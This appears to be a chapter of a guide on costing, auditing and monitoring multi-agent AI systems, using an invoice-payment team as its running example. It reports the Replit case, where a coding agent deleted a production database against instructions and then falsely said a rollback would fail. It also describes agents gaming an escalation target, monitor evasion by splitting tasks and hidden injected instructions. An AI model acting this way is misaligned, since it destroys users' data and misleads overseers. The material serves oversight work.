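Suppose the invoice agents cost $400 a day, half for computing and half for software licences and upkeep. The manager spends 4 hours reviewing the 60 cases they escalate, which costs $180 at $45 an hour. Twenty of the day's 1,000 invoices turn out to be wrong, and fixing them costs $25 each, or $500 in total.

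| | Cost for one day |
|---|---|
| Agents | $400 |
| Human review | $180 |
| Repairs | $500 |
| Total | $1,080 |

The agents got 980 invoices right the first time, so each correct invoice cost $1,080 / 980, or about $1.10. The agents account for only 37 percent of the $1,080. The manager's daily check of 20 random payments adds $60, which brings the cost per correct invoice to $1.16.

*ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software written by agents, divides human work into review and rework. It calculates the cost of rework by multiplying the share of results that people reject by the hours needed to fix each one and the fixer's hourly cost. At $45 an hour, a $25 repair takes about 33 minutes. A manager could therefore save money by making errors quicker to fix, even if the number of errors stayed the same.

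A model that is cheaper to run may cost more in the end. If another model halved the agents' cost to $200 but doubled the errors to 40, the total cost would be $1,380 for 960 correct invoices, or $1.44 each.

The same calculation works with published prices. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) compares models on 690 office tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of them at 35.5 cents a task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.5 percent at 7.6 cents. Fable costs 27.9 cents more per task and avoids 2.2 failures per hundred tasks, so each avoided failure costs about $13. Since the accounts manager's repairs cost $25 each, Fable is the cheaper choice, provided the gap between the models is the same for invoices. Fable also had a lower rate of harmful side effects, such as emails to the wrong person, at 1.9 percent compared with Gemini's 2.9 percent.

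Cost calculations should also include failed runs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares several agent designs on one programming task. The median failed run used 181,806 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), more than twice the 81,510 of the median completed run. The paper reports costs only for completed runs and gives the completion rate separately, which makes sense for comparing designs, but a manager's budget has to cover the failed runs too.

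The measured cost per correct invoice can fall simply because checking has got worse and fewer errors are found. If only ten of the 20 errors are found, the manager will count 990 correct invoices and $250 of repairs, and calculate a cost of 84 cents per correct invoice.

An average repair cost is also reliable only if no single error is very expensive. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If the company sent $4,900 to the wrong account and never got it back, that day's cost per correct invoice would rise to $6.10. The manager should record the largest losses separately.

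*READY or Not* (2026) points out that these costs depend on both the agents and their supervision. If the manager raised the approval limit from $5,000 to $10,000, she would spend less time on review but might have more errors to repair. The cost per correct invoice could therefore rise or fall even if the agents stayed the same.

### Auditing a random sample

The manager's daily check of 20 random payments also lets her estimate the error rate among the 940 a day that no person approves. Suppose she checks 300 payments over 15 working days and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

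(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, she sets this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean results, here 3 / 300.

There could still be errors, and a rate of 1 percent would mean about nine wrong payments a day. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, she would need to check about 3,000 payments without finding an error, which would take 150 working days.

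She can still use the audit to detect an exaggerated claim. If the true error rate were 2 percent, she would expect to find six errors in 300 payments and would have only a 0.2 percent chance of finding none.

The calculation assumes that she picks the payments at random and recognises every error. If she notices only 80 percent of errors, finding none in the sample shows only that the rate is below about 1.2 percent. The calculation also assumes a constant error rate. If a fault began on the last day, 280 of the 300 payments would predate it, so she should start a new sample whenever the model or its instructions change. She should also check more of the large payments, because a random sample will contain mostly small ones.

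### More activity than results

Numbers such as invoices processed or lines of code written are easy to collect, but they measure activity rather than results. Two large studies of software developers show that activity can increase much more than results do.

The first took place at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to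 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. They found a smaller increase, to about 1.46 times the earlier output. The exact effect remains uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

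The increase had effects that the chief technology officer's chosen metric did not capture. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company's spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold.

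Code quality may not have declined. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did follow-up bug fixes for AI-written code. But both measures track errors found after delivery, and He and colleagues warn that these measures don't capture defects and maintenance problems that take longer to appear.

Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few very active people were responsible for it.

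The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows the work further than the first, to finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compares how the two developers' output changed.

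Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Eastwood notes in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't publish software directly. A fairer comparison therefore leaves them out and gives 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases.

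Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. If both start at 1 and matter equally, a simple version is

Y = (½Xʳ + ½Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ.

Y is the output of the stage, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. With equal weights, chosen only for illustration, output rises by just 21 percent if AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26 percent. A company may therefore gain more by speeding up review than by generating more code.

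In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months after launch. The apps may have been worse, or people may need more time to find them. The study mostly covers public projects and consumer apps, so it doesn't show what happened to software that companies write for their own use.

### When a measure becomes a target

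Once a number becomes a target, people may find ways to improve it without improving the work, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This doesn't always happen. At the company with the pull-request target, developers could have raised their count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had manipulated the count, though the researchers couldn't measure how useful the extra code was.

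A target for escalations would be riskier. Suppose the accounts manager's employer wants to cut escalations from 60 a day to 45. A developer could train the model with a reward for finishing without help, or the company could get a similar effect by trying several sets of instructions and keeping the set that produces the fewest escalations.

The payment software still sends the 40 invoices above $5,000 to a person, so the cut has to come from the 20 with a problem. For 15 of those, the agents stop asking about a missing purchase order and choose the most likely one. This saves the manager an hour a day, worth $45. If eight of the guesses are wrong, fixing them costs $200, so the company loses $155 a day even though the team meets its target.

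The random audit would be slow to reveal this, since eight extra errors a day would add only two or three to a sample of 300. A better paired measure is the share of missed escalations:

cases that should have gone to a person but didn't / all cases that should have gone to a person.

Software can list every invoice that arrived without a purchase order number and check whether the agents escalated it. Here they failed to escalate 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The manager should also track how often the agents escalate a case that no rule required them to escalate and that she then approves unchanged. Otherwise, the agents could reduce missed escalations to zero by escalating every case.

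Other targets need a partner as well.

| Target | How the number can improve while the work gets worse | Measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| More invoices processed | The agents do the easy ones and leave the disputes | Age of the oldest unpaid invoice |
| Less review time | The reviewer approves without reading | Share of planted errors that the reviewer catches |
| Fewer errors found after delivery | Staff stop looking for errors | Error rate in a random sample of fixed size |
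| Fewer rule violations | Someone loosens the rules | Blocked attempts, and a list of changes to the rules |
| Greater consistency | The agents make the same mistake every time | Verified task success |

He and colleagues recommend that software teams with output targets also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their reliability scores could create a false sense of security if developers try to raise the scores without fixing the causes of failure.

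Pairing two measures works only if they come from different sources. If the agents decide which invoices lack a purchase order, a single mistake can both help them meet the escalation target and hide the cases they missed. The manager should therefore take the list of invoices without purchase orders from the software that receives the invoices, before any agent has read them.

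## Recording agents' work and detecting anomalies

A supplier complains that it received $1,250 for an invoice of $2,150. To find out what happened, the accounts manager has to trace the invoice through the orchestrator, a worker, the checking agent and the payment software. She would also have liked to detect the problem before the supplier complained.

Whether she can follow the invoice depends on what the traces contain. To spot problems early, she needs software that searches the traces for anomalies. An anomaly is behaviour that breaks a stated rule or departs from the agents' measured normal behaviour (the baseline), though it may be harmless.

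### What a trace must contain

The trace of this invoice might include these records:

| Record | Caused by | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Orchestrator | Gave the invoice to worker 3 |
| 2 | 1 | Worker 3 | Read the invoice: $2,150 |
| 3 | 2 | Worker 3 | Filled in the payment form: $1,250 |
| 4 | 3 | Checking agent | Compared the form with the invoice and passed it |
| 5 | 4 | Payment software | Paid $1,250 |

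Reading upwards from the payment, the manager can see that worker 3 read the right amount but wrote down the wrong one, and that the checking agent missed the mistake. The "caused by" column makes this possible. With six workers busy at once, several payments may leave within a second of each other, so times alone wouldn't reliably show which check belonged to which payment.

The records also need a shared trace number. The orchestrator creates one when the invoice arrives, and every agent has to pass it on with its messages. If an agent leaves it out, later records can't be linked to the earlier ones. This omission is most likely where work moves between systems, for example when the orchestrator sends a foreign invoice to a translation company's agent.

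A full record should include the agent's inputs, tool calls and results, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the permissions the agent had at the time. The manager can use the version information to compare the work before and after a change. Without the permissions, she can't tell whether an agent that edited a supplier's details broke a rule.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 ways of recording agents' work. Most record individual calls to models and tools well, but fewer record how one agent's action is connected to another's, what permissions applied or what reasons the agent gave. To connect two agents, the record must identify both of them and how they are related, as well as what each did.

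The survey distinguishes two places to collect records. Software built into the agents can capture their instructions and messages, but it covers only the programs it is installed in. Software at the boundary, such as the payment system, can record every attempted payment, whichever agent made it, but usually not the reason for it. Few of the methods combine the two. The accounts manager should have both, because a payment that appears in the bank's records but in no agent's trace is a reason for alarm.

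Traces can do harm if they leak. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn that a single break-in to a central log store can expose every agent's data. The invoice team's traces contain suppliers' bank details, so few people should have access to them.

### Common logging standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for traces, logs and measurements. Each record in a trace is called a span, and it can include a reference to its parent span, as in the "caused by" column. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* define common names for the details of model calls, agent work and tool use through the Model Context Protocol. If two vendors' agents use these names, one program can read both sets of records.

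The names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37, for example, replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name would miss newer records. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default, but should let users opt in. Two tools in the same company may therefore follow different versions.

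OpenTelemetry still labels its GenAI conventions "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), an article on a software vendor's website, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A company can use the conventions now, but it should note the version in each trace and keep the original records in case it has to convert them later.

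Even a finished standard wouldn't make all records comparable. One program may write "completed" when the payment form is ready, and another when the bank has sent the money. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* notes more generally that records with the same structure can have different meanings.

### Four ways to detect an anomaly

Ordinary monitoring checks for error messages, slow responses and broken connections, but agents can fail without any of these. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues describe a patient who asks an agent to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet the log contains no errors because every tool worked.

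Four methods can catch problems that ordinary monitoring misses. Most teams will want more than one, because their weaknesses differ.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and update them | None, since software can check before the action | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Statistical limits | Little to run, but they need weeks of reliable records | Hours to weeks | Single mistakes, small changes and faults already in the baseline |
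| Models trained on traces | Little per run if the model is small, but training takes thousands of labelled traces | Usually seconds, between steps | Faults unlike those in the training data |
| AI monitors | The most per run, because a general model reads everything | Seconds or minutes after a step or run | Errors the monitor would make too, and anything missing from the trace |

### Fixed rules

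The patient would have kept the appointment if a fixed rule had allowed the agent to cancel only after confirming a new one. Under such a rule, when the agent tries to cancel, software searches the trace for a confirmation. If there is none, the software blocks the cancellation and alerts a person. Fixed rules can also catch a stuck agent, for example by raising an alarm when it makes the same tool call with the same data three times in a row.

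Rules are poor at catching mistakes that depend on meaning. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent that handles expenses classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The agent reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim in the right order. The company could add a rule against the word "sightseeing", but that rule would miss other leisure expenses, such as a wine tasting.

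### Statistical limits

A statistical limit can reveal that something has changed even if nobody knows what to look for. The manager chooses a number to track, measures it while the agents are working well, and works out how much it normally varies. Software then compares each day's number with that baseline.

Suppose the invoice team normally escalates 60 of its 1,000 invoices a day, or 6 percent. If each invoice has the same chance of needing a person, independently of the others, the standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation around the average) is

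√(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 7.5.

A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations from the average:

60 + 3 × 7.5 = 82.5.

The software therefore raises an alarm at 83 or more escalations. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance on about one day in 500.

The limit catches large changes quickly. If a fault doubles the expected number to 120, the team will almost certainly cross the limit on the first day. But if the expected number rises only to 70, the team will cross it on about 6 percent of days, so the alarm will take about 16 working days on average to go off.

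A fall in escalations can matter too. When the company set a target of 45 escalations a day, the agents met it by guessing at missing purchase orders. The lower limit is 60 − 22.5, or 37.5, so a day with 45 escalations raises no alarm. Weekly totals would reveal the change, because over five days the manager would expect 300 escalations, with limits of about 250 and 350, and the actual total would be around 225. Totals over longer periods reveal smaller changes, but the manager finds out about them later.

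Real escalations are rarely independent. One supplier may send 20 invoices with the same missing number, and Mondays may be busier than Fridays. The manager should therefore check the calculated variation against her own daily counts. If the standard deviation of those counts is 12, the upper limit should be 96, because a limit of 83 would produce frequent false alarms.

The baseline can also mislead her. If the agents were already making a mistake when she measured the baseline, that mistake will count as normal. And if she recalculates the baseline from the latest month, a slow drift will move the limit too. She should keep a fixed baseline from a period when people checked the work closely, and start a new one only when she deliberately changes the agents.

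### An index of drift

One number can't describe everything an agent does, so researchers have tried combining several. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an "agent stability index" made up of twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the baseline. With R, T, C and B as the averages of the four groups, the index is

0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.

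R covers whether similar inputs still lead to similar answers, reasoning and confidence. T covers which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings. C covers coordination, measured by how often the agents agree, how many messages a handover takes and whether each agent keeps to its role. B covers the length of the answers, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene.

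The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Software then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Like other combined scores, the index can hide a serious failure. If coordination between the agents collapsed completely while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be

0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.75,

which is not below the limit, so there would be no alarm. Human intervention, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator", makes up less than 7 percent of the index. Here too, a separate limit for each measure would be safer. The index also measures change rather than quality, so an agent that has improved will lower it.

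Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and affected nearly half of the agents by interaction 600. Drifted systems succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for stable ones.

However, all of these results come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, with agents meant to behave like GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The paper's description of its method makes clear that the months were simulated, although its list of limitations mentions "observation windows" of 18 months and data from financial services, as if Rath had followed working agents. The drift rates therefore reflect the assumptions in the simulation and don't show how often deployed agents drift.

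Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath reports that people had to intervene about three times as often in drifting systems, but frequent intervention is one of the things that lowers the index.

The proposed causes are plausible for agents with long histories. Rath suggests that old material crowds out what matters now, and that an agent's small errors become input for its later work. The invoice workers start afresh with each invoice, so these problems should affect them less. Their work is more likely to change because someone updates the model or suppliers start sending different invoices.

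### Models trained on traces

A company can train a model on examples of normal and faulty runs instead of choosing what to measure. Developers collect traces and label each one, including the step where any fault began. They train the model to predict those labels, then use it to check new runs in progress.

In *TrajAD* (February 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a detector of this kind. They took successful runs on 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and using websites, altered one step of each run, and had a language model write the steps that followed, so they knew exactly where the fault was. Some faults made the task fail, and others only wasted steps. In a third type, the agent carried on when the task was impossible or already finished.

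This gave them 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty. People who reviewed a sample of 500 agreed with the type of fault in 96.2 percent of cases and with its location in 94.5 percent. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on most of the runs and kept 10 percent for testing. They compared the resulting model, TrajAD, with four small models without special training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Located the fault |
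|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of faulty runs that the model catches, and F1 combines the two. To count as locating a fault, a model had to name the exact step and describe the error in words reasonably close to the correct description. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score around 71.5 percent on the step alone, often by guessing.

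Training clearly helped, especially with locating faults. But TrajAD still missed more than one faulty run in six, and it failed to locate the fault almost half the time. This matters if software uses the location to decide where to restart the work.

TrajAD performed fairly well on a type of task it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues trained one version without any tasks set in simulated physical surroundings, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 was 83.1 percent, close to the 83.8 percent of the version trained on them, but it located only 38.3 percent of faults, compared with the other version's 52.5 percent.

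More training data didn't always help. Training on about 50,000 runs instead of the full set raised F1 to 85.3 percent and the share of located faults to 61.0 percent. A trained version of the larger Qwen3-8B did worse than TrajAD.

Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate faults "regardless of model scale". Their evidence doesn't support this, because the largest model they tested is far smaller than the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The faults are also artificial. A language model wrote the rest of each faulty run after the altered step, and this may have made the faults easier to recognise than real mistakes.

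The company would need thousands of labelled runs to train a detector for the invoice team. If perhaps five runs a day were abnormal, collecting enough real examples would take years, so the company would also have to create artificial faults. It might have to retrain the detector whenever the agents' tools or instructions changed.

### AI monitors that read whole runs

An AI monitor is a model that reads other agents' traces and flags suspicious behaviour. It needs no special training, so a company can give a general language model the agent's task, the rules and the trace, and ask whether anything is wrong and which records show it. Software then passes flagged cases to a person or stops the run. OpenAI uses monitors like this on its own agents.

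This method is suited to catching mistakes that depend on meaning. A monitor can read that the receipt was for a sightseeing tour and flag the classification, even though nobody wrote a rule about tours.

Wang and colleagues tested a monitor on 32 small tasks, such as processing a refund, and ran each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they changed one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it update the wrong order. The monitor read each run as it happened and could interrupt it. It detected all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the other 24.

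The test also shows why timing matters, because a run counted as a success only if the agent reached the right final result and did nothing unsafe along the way.

| What happened after a fault | Right result | No unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run ended | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The monitor interrupted the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |

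Repairs at the end corrected almost every result but couldn't undo the harm already done. The monitor prevented most of that harm, but in some runs the agent took an irreversible action before the next check. The invoice team's payments therefore need to be checked before the money leaves, however good the monitor is.

The perfect detection score is limited evidence of how well the monitor would work in practice. The researchers inserted the faults themselves, and ordinary mistakes may be harder to detect. With only 24 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12 percent even if the runs were independent, and repeated runs of the same tasks are not.

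Reading everything also costs money. If a monitor costs 2 cents per invoice, it will add $20 a day to the invoice team's bill. For a coding agent that works for hours, each check could cost far more. The company can save money by having the monitor read only the large payments, the runs that another method has flagged and a random sample of the rest.

Like the checking agent, a monitor can miss the same problems the workers miss, and hidden text in an invoice could contain instructions for the monitor too.

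### When every agent looks normal

A team can go wrong even when each agent's behavior looks normal on its own. Nguyen and colleagues describe a customer-service scenario with 45 agents and three separate monitoring systems, in which the agents pass cases around in circles.

Suppose the billing agent decides that a customer's problem is technical and passes it to the technical agent. The technical agent finds a fault in the customer's account and passes it to the accounts agent, which sees an unpaid bill and returns the case to billing. Each agent answers quickly and has a sensible reason for passing the case on. If a separate system monitors each agent, all three systems may show normal activity while the customer waits for an answer.

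The scenario is hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to suggest about 1,700 possible threats, which a specialist then reviewed. The scenario shows how such a failure could happen, but not how common it is.

To detect the circle, the company has to join the records of all the agents that handled the case. It can then set a simple rule, such as raising an alarm when a case returns to the same agent for the second time. This works only if every agent keeps the same case number, which links their records in the trace.

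Statistical limits set for each agent can also miss a problem that is spread across agents. Each of the six invoice workers handles about 167 invoices a day and escalates ten. Chance matters more with so few cases, so the upper limit for one worker is about 19. If a supplier's new invoice layout raises every worker's count to 15, none will cross that limit, but the team will escalate 90 invoices, which is above its limit of 83.

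Someone can also exploit this gap on purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an orchestrator can split a harmful task among several agents so that only their combined traces reveal it. The accounts manager's daily limit for each supplier already guards against the same thing happening by accident, because it applies to all six workers together.

She should also monitor measures that apply only to the team as a whole, such as the number of handovers per invoice and the number of messages the agents exchange for each finished payment. A sudden rise in messages may mean that agents are passing work back and forth. The rate at which the checking agent rejects payments is also useful, though, as with human interventions, a fall doesn't necessarily mean better work.

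An organisation can see everything its own agents do but miss a wider pattern that spans several companies, a problem Reid and colleagues call the "population-scale monitoring gap". If a supplier's faulty agent sends slightly wrong invoices to 50 customers, each customer may see only one or two odd cases. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents work together agree to share incident reports.

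### How many alarms are real

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose 5 of the invoice team's 1,000 runs a day are abnormal. A detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the 995 normal runs. It will raise

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 real alarms and 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 0.18,

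or about 18 percent. The detector is right about 98 percent of normal runs, but there are so many of them that the remaining 2 percent outnumber the real problems by more than four to one.

Five in 1,000 is a realistic rate for serious errors. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts found critical errors in 0.7 percent of 722 conversation segments handled by a customer-support agent. But reviewers who counted errors of any kind found them in about 12 percent of 13,615 conversations. If 12 percent of the invoice runs were abnormal, the same detector would raise about 126 alarms a day, and 86 percent of them would be real. The manager must therefore decide what counts as abnormal before she can judge a detector.

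Half of TrajAD's test runs were faulty, a much larger share than in the invoice team's work. If its precision and recall both refer to the faulty runs, it raised false alarms on about 17 percent of the normal ones. With the same performance, the invoice team would get about 169 false alarms and four real ones a day.

The detector with 2 percent false alarms would give the manager about 24 alarms a day. At 4 minutes each, they would take her about 98 minutes, of which 80 would go on false alarms. She already spends 4 hours on escalated invoices and 80 minutes on her random audit, so her working day would be almost full.

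Four minutes per alarm may be too optimistic. In *Agentic Observability* (2026), a study of IT alerts at Adobe, engineers who knew the systems took an average of 18 minutes to investigate an alert, and support staff took 33. These alerts weren't about agents, so the figures are only a rough guide. But at 18 minutes each, 24 alarms would take more than 7 hours, and the company would need another person just to deal with them.

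A reviewer who finds that four in five alarms are false may also stop taking them seriously. Some developers accepted sabotaged code despite an explicit warning, which suggests that this danger is real.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more faults. Catching all five abnormal runs instead of 90 percent of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 18 to 20 percent, while flagging 1 percent of normal runs instead of 2 would raise it to 31 percent.

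A second check can also reduce the reviewer's work. Suppose a different model compares each flagged run with the original documents and dismisses 80 percent of the false alarms, but also 10 percent of the real ones. The manager would then get about eight alarms a day, half of them real, but the system would catch 81 percent of abnormal runs rather than 90.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed run could do. For a changed bank account, the manager might prefer to see every alarm and have the software hold the payment until she has reviewed it. For a misspelled product description, a weekly summary would be enough.

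Even without the second check, the detector misses one abnormal run every two days on average. The manager can't drop her random audit, because it is the only one of these checks that covers runs nobody had reason to suspect.

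## Finding the cause of a failure and restarting work

In a random audit, the accounts manager finds a $2,400 payment for an invoice the company had already paid that morning. The loss is small, but the same fault may have affected other invoices, and the agents are still sending money while she investigates.

In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues divide the upkeep of agents into monitoring, detecting anomalies, finding the root cause and resolving it. When agents can spend money or delete data, the manager has to stop the affected agents, withdraw their access, save the traces and undo what she can before she looks for the cause. Once she knows the cause, she can test a repair on the recorded case and restart the team with tighter limits.

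### Stopping the agents and undoing the damage

Under her delegation record, she must stop the whole team if a payment may have gone to the wrong account, but the record has no rule about paying the right account twice. She blocks all payments in the payment software, which works whichever agent is at fault. Shutting down the agents first would be riskier, because one of them might stop after sending a payment and before recording it. With payments blocked, she lets each agent finish its current step and then stops it.

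A stopped agent still has its access. A scheduled job could restart it, or another program could use the same password, so she also suspends the agents' permission to prepare payments. If an agent has passed permissions on to another company's agent, she has to cancel those too.

She then copies the traces to storage the agents can't change, since a restart may erase their working notes. Wang and colleagues warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that even detailed logs don't always contain enough evidence. A trace may show that a worker opened a supplier's record without showing what the record contained at the time, so she also saves a copy of the records.

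To find out what needs undoing, she searches the bank's records for payments with the same supplier and invoice number. She finds three more double payments in the past 20 working days. The suppliers can return the money or deduct it from their next bills.

Meanwhile, new invoices keep arriving. Processing one day's invoices by hand would take 67 hours of work, even at 4 minutes each, so her staff pay only the urgent ones. The growing backlog puts her under pressure to restart before she understands the fault.

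### The Replit database

A case from July 2025 shows why someone other than the agent should check whether damage can be undone. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

According to Lemkin's posts, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand.

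Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and said it should never have been possible. He pointed out that users could restore a whole project from a backup with one click, and he promised a refund and an investigation. Both accounts include the deletion and the possibility of recovery, but they give less information about the cause. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour that isn't true.

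### Common kinds of failure

Knowing how teams of agents usually fail makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks, many in programming and mathematics. The traces, or records of each run, averaged over 15,000 lines. Annotators first read more than 150 of them without a preset list of failures, noted what went wrong and grouped similar problems. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

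Three annotators then tested the resulting categories by labelling the same traces independently. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. In the first round, on five traces, kappa was 0.24. The annotators discussed their disagreements and rewrote, split and merged the categories, and kappa eventually rose to 0.88. When OpenAI's o1 model labelled traces with the finished categories, its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

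The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Group | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Repeating a step (17%), disobeying the task's requirements (11%), not knowing when to stop (10%) |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (14%), failing to ask for clarification (12%), drifting off the task (7%) |
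| Checking the work | 21% | Stopping too early (8%), missing or incomplete checks (7%), incorrect checks (7%) |

The exact shares deserve little weight, because another diagram in the same paper puts checking failures at 31 percent instead of 21, and the systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, which are now old. The kinds of failure also depend on the team's design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some failures on the list, including repeated steps, occur only when the agents share one process, not when each agent keeps its own context. Teams whose agents keep separate contexts have other problems, such as an agent never discovering that another has a useful ability.

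The high agreement is also partly due to the people who reached it having spent hours settling the definitions together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced the list to four categories and had three annotators choose the main one for each failure. Their kappa, using a version for more than two people, was 0.62. All three picked the same point of failure in 74 percent of cases.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to prevent these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. They tried clearer roles and a different team structure, which improved one programming team's results by 15.6 percent but didn't make it reliable. This suggests organisation matters, but doesn't show how much a stronger model would have helped.

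### The decisive error

The categories describe what went wrong but don't identify which mistake sank a particular run. The traces of the double payment show this sequence:

| Step | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Gave the invoice to worker 2 |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Heard nothing for five minutes and gave the same invoice to worker 5, without cancelling the first assignment |
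| 3 | Worker 2 | Prepared a payment of $2,400 |
| 4 | Checking agent | Compared the form with the documents and passed it |
| 5 | Worker 5 | Opened the supplier's record, overlooked the payment already waiting there and prepared another $2,400 |
| 6 | Checking agent | Compared the second form with the documents and passed it |
| 7 | Payment software | Sent both payments |

The payment software checks for duplicates only among payments that the bank has confirmed, and the first had not yet been confirmed. The payments totaled $4,800, which was below the $5,000 daily limit for one supplier, so nobody had to approve them.

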